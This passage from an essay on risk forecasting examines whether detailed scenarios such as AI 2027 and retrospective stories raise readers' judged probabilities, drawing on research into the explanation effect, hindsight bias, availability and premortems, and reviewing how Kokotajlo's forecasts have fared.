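If serious neglect instead has only a 5% chance but would give each route to disaster a 60% chance, each route again has a 3% chance overall. The total is only about 5%, because almost all the disasters happen in the same few futures.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards, where a shared weakness makes disaster *more* likely. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor core. Slovic and colleagues recount that their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. Multiplying five small chances of failure would have given a far too low estimate of the chance that all five would fail together.

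### Chains of success and chains of failure

Arguments about AI risk often depend on which outcome requires a long chain of events. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, argues in a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, that survival does, though people tend to think catastrophe does. In his view, the state of the world has to leave room for a good outcome, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the organisations that build those systems have to use the solution. Ruin is "disjunctive" in the sense that failure at any one of these is enough to cause it.

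If each of the three requirements had a 60% chance of being met (an invented figure), and the three were independent, all of them would be met only 22% of the time. The chance of ruin would be 78%, even though each requirement would probably be met.

Critics can answer that this argument is also a chain, and that a pessimist can make survival look as improbable as they like by adding requirements. Meeting one requirement may also make the others more likely to be met, since a society careful enough to solve the technical problem is probably more likely to use the solution. If all three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 60%. Some requirements may also be unnecessary, perhaps because the technical problem turns out to be easy or governments stop the most dangerous projects in time. There can be many routes to survival too, and a fair estimate has to include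 them.

Yudkowsky warns against adding details to a forecast, but he also warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his chance of winning about 2%, and Trump won the nomination the next year.

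Yudkowsky criticizes how people arrive at numbers like 2%, though one surprising result doesn't show that the number itself was wrong. People find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than most people thought, and should have a far better than even chance of surviving the sixth. If the chances for the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been 14%. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, and they forget that an event might happen without passing through every stage on the list. Marcus's calculation for AI 2027 is open to the same criticisms.

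The two warnings are compatible because the multiplication is correct. The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that people can use the name of a fallacy as an excuse to ignore any long argument against a scenario, even though some events do need many unlikely things to happen. People may also set the probabilities of later stages too high, if being given a cause biases their estimates in the way Tversky and Kahneman proposed. In both cases, a forecaster has to defend each conditional probability and then ask how else the outcome could happen.

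### How Kokotajlo's team wrote AI 2027

The best-known attempt to forecast AI with a story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus criticised. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then about what would follow, and continued to an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. The first ending they finished was the disastrous one. They added the second, in which the leading company slows down, to show a more hopeful outcome as well, from roughly the same starting point.

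Kokotajlo described the process to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The work took about five people more than half a year. When they reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games for ideas. In one game, somebody suggested having very capable AI systems design a reliable lie detector. The players realised that it could make treaties much easier to enforce, and that a president could also use it to test officials for loyalty. Nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before. Working through a story can help at least its writers unpack the future into specific possibilities.

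More than 100 people commented on a draft, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo still distinguishes it from ordinary fiction, which he says people write to entertain or to prove a point. He considers most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality accurately. His team chose the events as their best guess at what would happen, and he says they had no particular lesson in mind.

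That is a good reason to trust AI 2027 more than a film about robots, but it doesn't show that readers will judge the scenario's probability correctly. Alexander's rewriting made the story more absorbing without adding evidence, so even an honest forecast can have the effects that critics worry about.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", though he gave no number. He expected the real future to resemble it in broad terms. He also thought more scenarios would help, because readers who see several are less likely to take one as certain. His team held a contest for alternatives and got about 15 entries, most of them poor.

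Kokotajlo also thinks stories can make a future seem less plausible. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writers sometimes try to describe in detail a future they expect and find plot holes they can't fix. This is an advantage of the method, but mainly for the writer, since readers see only the stories that survived.

### How the forecasts have fared

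Kokotajlo had already published a detailed history of the future in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the publication date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

A reader on the forum LessWrong graded the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The reader judged 19 of the 35 predictions fully correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions fully correct for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

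Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier in 2026. He had foreseen that language models would write notes to themselves before answering, that developers would combine models into teams, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He had also predicted a fight over chip exports to China, but he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. New chip factories opened more slowly than he expected. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, and he now thinks that was probably wrong.

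Kokotajlo predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in 2025, and thought companies would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents arrived that year, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. A reader who thought agents were only as likely as the Diplomacy story would have put their probability much too low.

The record of *What 2026 Looks Like* shows that a detailed story by a well-informed writer can be a good guide to the near future. But it is only one essay, and people pay attention to it partly because its predictions did well. People have mostly forgotten the stories from 2021 whose predictions were inaccurate, so nobody knows how it compares with a typical one.

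AI 2027 itself seemed too fast at first. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, was very accurate, but the one on mid-2026 was more of a miss because China had not merged its AI projects as the story said it would.

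Kokotajlo and his colleagues' forecasts have also moved closer to the scenario. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human team in the world. They had revised their views after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted it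 would five months later.

Readers who dismissed the scenario's timing because it sounded like science fiction were therefore too confident. The evidence so far is about the speed of AI research, and we can infer much less from it about whether AI systems will turn against people, as they do in the darker ending.

### From one story to the whole category

Critics of concrete stories can accept that an outcome's probability adds up across the many ways it could happen, and still object that readers don't do this addition. Few people finish the blackout history and then list nine other ways for the lights to go out. Readers remember the one story, and may raise their estimate for blackouts in general according to how convincing it felt.

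A newly noticed route should add at most its own probability to the total. Someone who had already allowed for nine of the ten routes to a blackout would have a total of 24%, and the tenth would raise it to 26%. Someone who had thought of none of them should go from zero to 3%. If a reader goes from 5% to 25% after one story about a 3% route, the route accounts for at most 3 of the 20 percentage points.

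Defenders can reasonably answer that a reader who discovers one overlooked danger has learned something about their own blind spots and may suspect that there are others. The story may also contain a true fact that affects many routes at once. If two suppliers serve most of the grid, a cyberattack on one of them is more dangerous too. Both are good reasons to raise the estimate by more than 3 percentage points, but a reader who has such a reason should be able to state it.

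Most readers probably don't correct their estimates by such reasoning. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. Their example is the biologists who first raised the remote risk that genetic engineering might create dangerous organisms, and soon regretted it. According to a 1978 account they quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

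The students who judged the fault trees hardly noticed when half the named causes were missing, and they gave one cause more weight when it was listed as two. If readers treat stories the same way, two novels that describe the same route to an AI disaster could raise their estimates more than one would.

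## Whether imagining an outcome raises its judged probability

Someone who reads the blackout history spends several minutes treating the blackout as an event that happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar state of mind by having people imagine or explain an event and then judge how likely it is. Imagining or explaining an event usually makes people more confident that it will happen, a result called the explanation effect. Most participants in these experiments made up the details themselves, whereas readers of a story get them from the writer, so the results apply to stories only indirectly.

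### Elections, cable television and disease

In a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues, described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), participants read a psychiatric patient's detailed case history and then explained something the patient might have done later, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them judge it more likely.

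Writing an explanation might have this effect because it links the patient's past to the event. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event was enough. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also explained the victory they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions.

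Imagining a Carter victory provides no new evidence about the voters, so the difference between the groups' estimates was unjustified. That difference doesn't show which group's estimates were better.

Carroll's second experiment had a less consistent result. In it, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches that follow the season. But the two groups predicted similar records for the team, which is odd, because a team normally has to win most of its games to get such an invitation. The effect of imagining an event on a forecast may depend on the question asked.

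In four experiments published in 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tested personal events rather than public ones. People who imagined winning a contest or being under arrest came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, according to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 paper. This shows that imagining can affect real decisions, but it is weak evidence about judged probability, because homeowners choose whether to subscribe and imagining cable television may just have made them want it.

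Sherman and colleagues also found that imagining a disease could raise people's estimates of their chance of catching it if the disease was easy to picture, but lowered them if it was hard to picture. A headache, for example, is easier to picture than an inflamed liver.

### Why imagining might raise the estimate

Both Carroll and Sherman and colleagues explained their results by availability, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. A student in the election experiment might picture Carter giving a victory speech. When later asked who will win, the student recalls that picture at once, but no picture of Ford winning comes to mind as quickly. The student takes this ease as a sign that Carter will probably win. Judging by ease is often sensible, because common events usually come to mind more easily than rare ones, but here the ease comes from the experimenter's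 instructions.

Koehler (1991) proposed a different process in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a review of these experiments. Koehler argued that someone who explains or imagines a possibility temporarily assumes that it is true, and then checks how well it accounts for the evidence. The assumption changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it. They become more confident in that possibility and less confident in others, which they haven't tested in the same way. If Koehler is right, any task in which people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it. Reading a retrospective story may be such a task, because the story states its outcome as fact throughout.

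Suppose a reader gives a long blackout a 5% chance and then learns that grid operators are cutting their manual crews. If a blackout is coming, the reader thinks, there was a 90% chance of seeing such cuts. But companies often cut costs, and there might be an 80% chance of seeing the same cuts if no blackout is coming. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a blackout should become

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.059,

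which is a probability of about 5.6%. A reader who only considers the world in which the blackout happens will notice the 90% and miss the 80%, and may take the cuts as strong evidence.

The two accounts overlap because, as Hirt and Markman point out, both imply that people end up with more thoughts that favour the outcome they explained. But in the availability account, at least as Sherman and colleagues use it, how easily those thoughts come to mind has a special role, and the evidence for that role is mixed.

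One classic availability result has been replicated. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman found that people think certain letters appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, although the reverse is true, presumably because words are easier to think of by their first letter. A 2016 project found the same error among about 2,900 people, according to FORRT's *Availability*, part of a database of replications.

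Findings about the *feeling* of ease have held up less well. Many experiments ask people to list either a few examples of something or many. Listing many is hard, and people are supposed to conclude from the difficulty that the examples are rare. Groncki and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the original 1991 experiment with 661 people and found no effect on their ratings of assertiveness. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) had combined the results of many such experiments, but Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, could fully explain the 200 significant results.

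These failures make the feeling of ease a less convincing explanation. They do less damage to Koehler's account, which doesn't depend on that feeling. They also don't refute Carroll, because students who had just imagined a Carter victory had it in mind, however easily the thoughts came.

### When people only read the outcome

The experiments most relevant to Koehler's claim, reported in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006), studied how people judge the chance of an outcome under a stated condition, without asking them to imagine or explain it. They used word association, in which people see one word and say the first other word that comes to mind. Earlier surveys had recorded how often people gave each answer, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with the actual frequencies.

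Thirty Hebrew-speaking undergraduates saw 45 pairs of words. For each pair, they estimated what percentage of people would respond to the first word with the second.

| Type of word pair | Actual percentage | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0% | 8.4% |
| Weakly associated | 4.4% | 62.1% |
| Strongly associated | 23.9% | 78.3% |

Across the 45 pairs, the students' estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average was 9.4%. Even a weak connection made an answer seem very common.

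In another experiment, Koriat and colleagues took the two most common answers to each of 20 words. For "chimney", these were "smoke", which 49% of people say, and "house", which 15% say. One group of students estimated the percentage of people who give one of the answers to each word, and another group did the same for the other answer. The two groups' average estimates added up to 142.9%, when the true total was 39.5%. Even when the same students judged both answers, their estimates added up to 128.8%.

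Koriat and colleagues think that seeing an answer changes how people understand the question. For example, "smoke" draws attention to a lit fire, and "house" to a roof. People may also follow the association in the wrong direction. In English, 92% of people who see "cheddar" answer "cheese", but only 5% of people who see "cheese" answer "cheddar". Someone who sees both words together notices how closely they are related and can easily overestimate how many people would answer "cheddar" to "cheese".

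A story can cause the same confusion between P(outcome | condition) and P(condition | outcome). Perhaps 90% of long blackouts happen on grids that depend on very few software suppliers, but only 2% of such grids have a long blackout in any decade. The blackout history's ending draws attention to the shared suppliers and makes them look ominous, but a forecaster needs the 2%. Koriat and colleagues compare the error they found to hindsight bias, although in their case the outcome distorts a forecast instead of a memory.

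Word associations are very different from national disasters, so the size of these errors is little guide to how much a story would change an estimate. The students also ranked the pairs fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64 between their estimates and the true figures. Someone who overestimates the probability of every disaster they read about may still be able to tell which ones are more likely.

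### Repetition and concrete detail

A reader may come across the same disaster in several stories. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of imagining an event repeatedly with 30 students in Boston. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random into 90 prompts. For each prompt, the student spent 12.5 seconds imagining a positive, negative or neutral encounter that might happen within five years. The next day, the students imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

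Repetition raised the average rating of negative encounters from 2.27 to 2.77, and of positive ones from 2.47 to 2.81. The average for neutral encounters rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students whose ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in emotional arousal, detail and how easily they could imagine the encounters. The experiment had too few students to show which of these mattered.

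Szpunar and Schacter chose to ask about plausibility instead of likelihood because a chance meeting with a particular friend in a particular place is so improbable that likelihood ratings might all have stayed near the bottom of the scale. Their experiment therefore suggests that repeatedly imagining an emotional disaster makes it easier to believe it could happen, but it does not show that people judge it more probable.

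Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, found that people thinking abstractly gave lower probabilities than people thinking concretely, even when an unrelated task had prompted that way of thinking. A story with specific places, dates and people might therefore raise probability estimates partly by making readers think concretely.

Some of the evidence for the theory behind this result has failed to replicate. In 2006, Wakslak, Trope and two colleagues reported the reverse effect, in which people think more abstractly about unlikely events. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*, repeated two of those experiments with 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect in either. They also found signs of selective reporting in the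 earlier results. They did not test whether concrete thinking raises probability estimates, but their results are a reason for caution.

In *Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks*, Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016) found that people judged risks to be more likely when they thought concretely. According to the abstract, reprinted in barfblog's *Estimating risk*, changing how abstractly lay people thought could also improve their estimates of both small and large probabilities. Concrete thinking seemed to help professional risk managers estimate the probability of common events, but abstract thinking did not help them with extremely unlikely ones. If concrete thinking mainly raises estimates, it will improve accuracy only for people whose estimates start too low.

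### Imagined floods

Nobody seems to have repeated Carroll's election experiment directly. Support for the explanation effect comes from many different experiments with similar results, on topics such as football games and people's own performance at puzzles. Most were done before psychologists commonly registered their plans in advance, so experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

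In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) registered their plan in advance and found that imagining an outcome had no effect on its judged risk. Half of their 170 students in Bergen imagined climate disasters happening to them, such as driving on flooded roads and finding water in a basement. The other half thought in general terms about how often floods and extreme temperatures might occur. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who imagined personal episodes rated their own risk from floods at 4.75 on average, and the others rated it at 4.89. The ratings for climate change as a whole were 6.46 and 6.56. Bø and Wolff had also found no effect in an earlier experiment about terrorist attacks.

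These results count against the idea that any vivid exercise will increase people's sense of danger. They are weaker evidence about judged probability, because the climate experiment asked how risky it would be *if* the student experienced more floods, which someone could answer by considering only the damage. The personal episodes were also only slightly more vivid than the general thoughts (5.51 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale), and the ratings for climate change had little room to rise. Bø and Wolff cite an earlier study that did measure perceived probability. In that study, imagining future environmental problems led people to act in more environmentally friendly ways, apparently because the problems seemed more likely.

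Research on false memories also suggests that the effect varies from person to person. In these experiments, people imagine a childhood event that they think probably never happened to them. The review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* counted 17 valid tests of whether imagining the event made people more confident that it had happened. Eleven found a significant increase and six did not. Only a minority of people changed their ratings. A story might similarly raise readers' average estimate of a risk's probability by persuading only a few of them.

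### From imagining to reading

The effect may be weaker when people read a story than when they imagine one. A student who imagines Carter winning will choose details that seem believable, while a reader gets the writer's details and may find some of them silly. Readers can also skim, or remember that somebody made the story up.

But someone who is given an answer can also be *more* confident in it than the person who produced it. In *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, Koehler and Harvey (1997) gave 14 people in London the outlines of 60 countries, with a few facts such as population. These people guessed each country and estimated the chance that they were right. Another 14 people estimated the chance that each of those guesses was right. The guessers' average confidence was 38% and the observers' was 50%, but only 32% of the guesses were correct.

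Koehler and Harvey suggest that the guessers were less confident because they had considered other countries before choosing one. By the same reasoning, a writer who has discarded several endings may be less sure of the published one than a reader who never saw the others. Kokotajlo's low estimate for the exact events of AI 2027 fits this pattern.

The difference shrank when people guessed the dates of historical events, and it reversed when they chose drug doses for simulated psychiatric patients. The people choosing the doses gave themselves a 60% chance of success and observers gave them 53%, but the true rate was 27%. Having some control over the outcome may have made the people choosing overconfident. Writing about a disaster is probably more like guessing a country, because the writer isn't trying to bring the disaster about.

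In the date task, some observers also gave their own date after seeing someone else's guess. Their dates differed from that guess by about 82 years on average, while independent guesses were about 167 years apart. Readers who have just finished a detailed story about one future may likewise find it hard to imagine a very different one.

In Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), people read a doctor's estimate of the probability that a hypothetical operation would succeed, with either positive or negative reasons for it. The estimate was the same in both versions, but people who read the positive reasons were more optimistic. So a text can change how likely an outcome feels even when it states the probability, and printing a number beside a frightening story might not fully correct the impression the story gives.

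A finished story can therefore probably make readers judge an outcome more likely, even if they do not deliberately imagine it. The size of this effect is unknown because none of these experiments compared a long story with a plain forecast of the same disaster.

### When a story makes a disaster seem less likely

If Sherman and colleagues are right, some stories meant to warn readers about a technology will make them judge the bad outcome less likely. This should happen when a reader tries to picture the outcome, fails, and takes the failure as a sign that it won't happen.

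Most people can picture Lisbon without power for nine days, but it is much harder to picture a financial collapse that begins when thousands of trading programs react to one another within milliseconds, with nobody on the trading floor to watch. Someone who struggles through a long account of that collapse may judge it less likely than someone who reads a one-sentence forecast. A writer could make the collapse easier to picture by adding a villain, but readers might then worry about villains and still ignore the trading programs.

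Readers who lower their estimate simply because they can't picture the events are usually making a mistake. Few people can picture what happens inside a phone, but phones still work. Readers have a better reason for doubt when they can't see how one step leads to the next, because the story may have left out something that would stop the disaster. Until somebody explains the missing step, it makes sense to lower the probability of that route, but not of routes that don't need the step.

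There is little evidence that people respond in this way to technology. Before their main experiment, Bø and Wolff surveyed tourists in Bergen about events such as floods and extinctions, and found a correlation of 0.44 between how easily people could imagine an event's consequences and how likely they thought the event was. That fits the prediction, but people may find it easier to imagine events that they already expect. A better test would give readers the same checkable facts about a technological failure, in either easily pictured or abstract terms, and compare their probability estimates with those of people who saw only a one-line forecast.

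## Whether looking back adds to the effect

In the experiments on imagining, people thought about an event that might happen. A retrospective story makes the ending certain and also moves the events into the past. Psychologists have studied these two changes separately. Judged probability clearly rises when people know the ending, but there is little evidence that placing events in the past raises it.

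### Being told the ending

Someone has outcome knowledge if they learn how an event turned out before judging how likely that outcome was. Baruch Fischhoff, later a co-author of *Fault Trees*, measured its effect on students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the experiments from a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One passage described Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and could hardly find the enemy in the mountains.

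One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence, which gave one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Three of those groups therefore learned something false. These are the average estimates from 100 English-speaking students, with 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Estimate from students who knew no ending | Estimate from students told of this outcome |
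|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 170.6%, though the campaign could have only one of these endings.

Fischhoff ran the test six times, also using a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave a higher probability to an outcome if they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of the students who thought an outcome had happened gave it a probability of 100%, so nearly all of them seem to have understood that Fischhoff was asking how likely it had been beforehand.

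Fischhoff also expressed the rise as a change in odds. Learning that an outcome had happened multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average, and the multiplier tended to be larger for unlikely outcomes. An invented ending should not change the odds. But if it had the same effect as Fischhoff's sentence, a reader who gave a long blackout a 5% chance would raise that to about 9%.

The students could not set the ending aside. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. Another 94 had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who didn't.

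Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The engineer's report in the blackout history probably seems more important for the same reason. Readers who know about the nine days without power see it as an unmistakable warning, but in January it would have been one fault report among many.

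### Why the past looks inevitable

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, gives the example of Carl Bowles, a murderer who fled in 1974 while on an overnight pass from an Oregon prison. A local newspaper wrote that Bowles's record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. But Bowles had been a model prisoner, and the warden had to decide whether to grant the pass without knowing that Bowles would flee.

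The narrators of retrospective stories often sound like that newspaper. The grandfather who narrates Chesney's story says there were plenty of warnings, and Oreskes and Conway's historian finds that people had predicted the collapse. This complaint builds hindsight bias into the story, and a reader who trusts the narrator may adopt the bias.

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast, believe that the outcome had to happen, or believe that they could have seen it coming. Fischhoff found that students who made predictions before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone reading a story about a blackout has usually made no forecast to misremember, so the belief that the outcome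 had to happen matters more here. Roese and Vohs report that this belief is stronger when the events have a simple causal explanation, and that better stories produce more hindsight bias.

One explanation Fischhoff suggests is that people reason backwards from the ending. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance would have got lost. In the blackout history, events could have gone differently if the supplier had tested the update properly or the engineer's colleague had read the report. A narrator who starts from the blackout has no reason to mention these possibilities.

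People can also keep believing an explanation made in hindsight after its main evidence proves wrong. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (Fischhoff, 1980) describes an example from Sigmund Freud's biography of Leonardo da Vinci. Leonardo recalled a kite touching his lips in the cradle, but Freud's German translation called the bird a vulture. Freud built much of his analysis on the fact that the Egyptian hieroglyphs for "vulture" and "mother" are the same. After the error was found, the editors of Freud's collected works decided that the rest of the analysis was strong enough to stand without it.

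Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, according to Fischhoff. Arguing that things could have turned out differently works better, but does not seem to remove the bias completely.

### Past events without an ending

All of Fischhoff's students knew that the events were in the past, including those who didn't know the ending. That raises the possibility that people judge anything in the past to be more likely, whether or not they know how it turned out. Fischhoff tested this with five experiments in *The Effect of Temporal Setting on Likelihood Estimates* (1976), placing possible outcomes in either the past or the future. According to a footnote in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the setting had no effect on how likely people thought the outcomes were.

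This is compatible with the large effect of knowing the ending, because people who see a past date learn that the matter is over but not how it ended. Fischhoff writes that someone who reads about the Gurkha campaign without learning who won is in much the same position as an observer at the time. Most people would find it as hard to guess the winner of a village football match played in 1958 as the winner of one next Saturday.

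If the same holds for stories, changing "the grid will fail in March 2031" to "the grid failed in March 2031" should have little effect on a reader's estimate of the risk, because both sentences present the failure as certain. Changing "could fail" to "failed" may have a much larger effect. A present-tense scenario such as AI 2027, which also states its events as facts, may therefore affect judged probability about as much as a retrospective one.

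That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Fischhoff changed when an event took place, whereas a retrospective story keeps the event in the future and moves the narrator after it. A later finding suggests that a past setting may even lower estimates. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) reports that Hanko and Gilovich found in 2008 that people think both winning and losing a coin toss are more likely if the toss is in the future than if it is in the past. The two probabilities should add up to 100% in either case, so at least one set of estimates must be incoherent.

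### When the reader knows the ending is invented

Fischhoff wanted the students to believe the endings he gave them. In one experiment he varied the order of the events, partly to stop students sitting next to each other from discovering the deception. Readers of the blackout history know that March 2031 has not happened yet, so an invented ending may affect them less.

One reason is that a real outcome can be evidence. Fischhoff imagines somebody who knows of four wars just like the Gurkha campaign, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win another, that makes three out of five, so the person could reasonably raise the probability of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60%. An invented victory wouldn't justify that change. Some of the students' 10.8-point rise may have come from this kind of learning, although Fischhoff doubted it.

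Fischhoff also suggests that people who hear that something happened may start at a probability of 100% and adjust down too little. This explanation wouldn't apply to most readers of fiction, who have no reason to start at 100%.

Fischhoff's preferred explanation could apply to stories told from the future. He thought that people who learn an ending immediately fit it into what they already know, which changes the meaning of the earlier events. Readers have to do much the same thing to follow a plot. Koehler's account of imagination leads to a similar prediction, because it only requires people to treat an outcome as true for a while. The students who tried to ignore the ending still showed about 85% of the usual rise, so deciding to disregard an ending may not undo the reinterpretation. But those students believed the ending, and it may be harder to ignore something they believed than something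 they knew was made up.

An invented ending probably has some of the effect of a real one, but Fischhoff's figures don't show how much. To measure it, an experimenter could give people the Gurkha passage with no ending, with an ending presented as true, or with the same ending presented as a novelist's invention. If the last two groups gave similar estimates, knowing that the ending was invented would do little to protect people from its effect.

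### Certainty, perspective and the 30% figure

Fischhoff's students judged how likely an outcome was. In their 1989 paper *Back to the Future*, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how people explain an outcome. They were interested in prospective hindsight, which they defined as "generating an explanation for a future event as if it had already happened" (quoted in Lenski, *Future-proof an agreement with a premortem*). Anyone who writes a retrospective story has to generate such an explanation.

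Prospective hindsight changes both how certain an event is and whether people look ahead to it or back on it. Mitchell and colleagues separated the two. A person can look ahead to an event that might happen or definitely will, and can look back on one that definitely happened or may not have. The difference in explanations came from certainty. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

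This fits Fischhoff's results, in which a known ending mattered but a past setting did not. It also suggests how a retrospective frame could raise judged probability even if the past tense itself has no effect. Writers or readers who take the blackout as certain may think of more ways it could happen, and breaking an event down into more causes tends to make it seem more likely.

But more reasons are not necessarily better ones, and Collins points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why a grid might fail, of which five are real dangers, and then assumes that the grid has failed and adds three more. If none of the three is a real danger, the list is 30% longer but no more useful, and the share of real dangers has fallen from 50% to 38%.

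The psychologist Gary Klein made the finding famous in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, but changed its meaning. He wrote that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The original result was about how many reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were correct. To test correctness, researchers would need to compare the reasons with what eventually caused the outcomes.

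Other sources have changed the result further. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* credits the same 1989 study with showing that people who imagine an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". This turns a result about the length of a list into a success rate for predictions. A reader could easily conclude that research had shown retrospective stories to be good forecasts.

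### What premortems do

Klein cited the study in support of the premortem, a planning exercise in which the leader explains a project plan and then tells the team to assume that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each member writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. The team then shares the reasons one at a time and looks for ways to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it.

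In a premortem, a team tells a short story that looks back on the failure of its own plan, so trials of the method are some of the closest evidence on how such stories affect people's expectations. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then looked for solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

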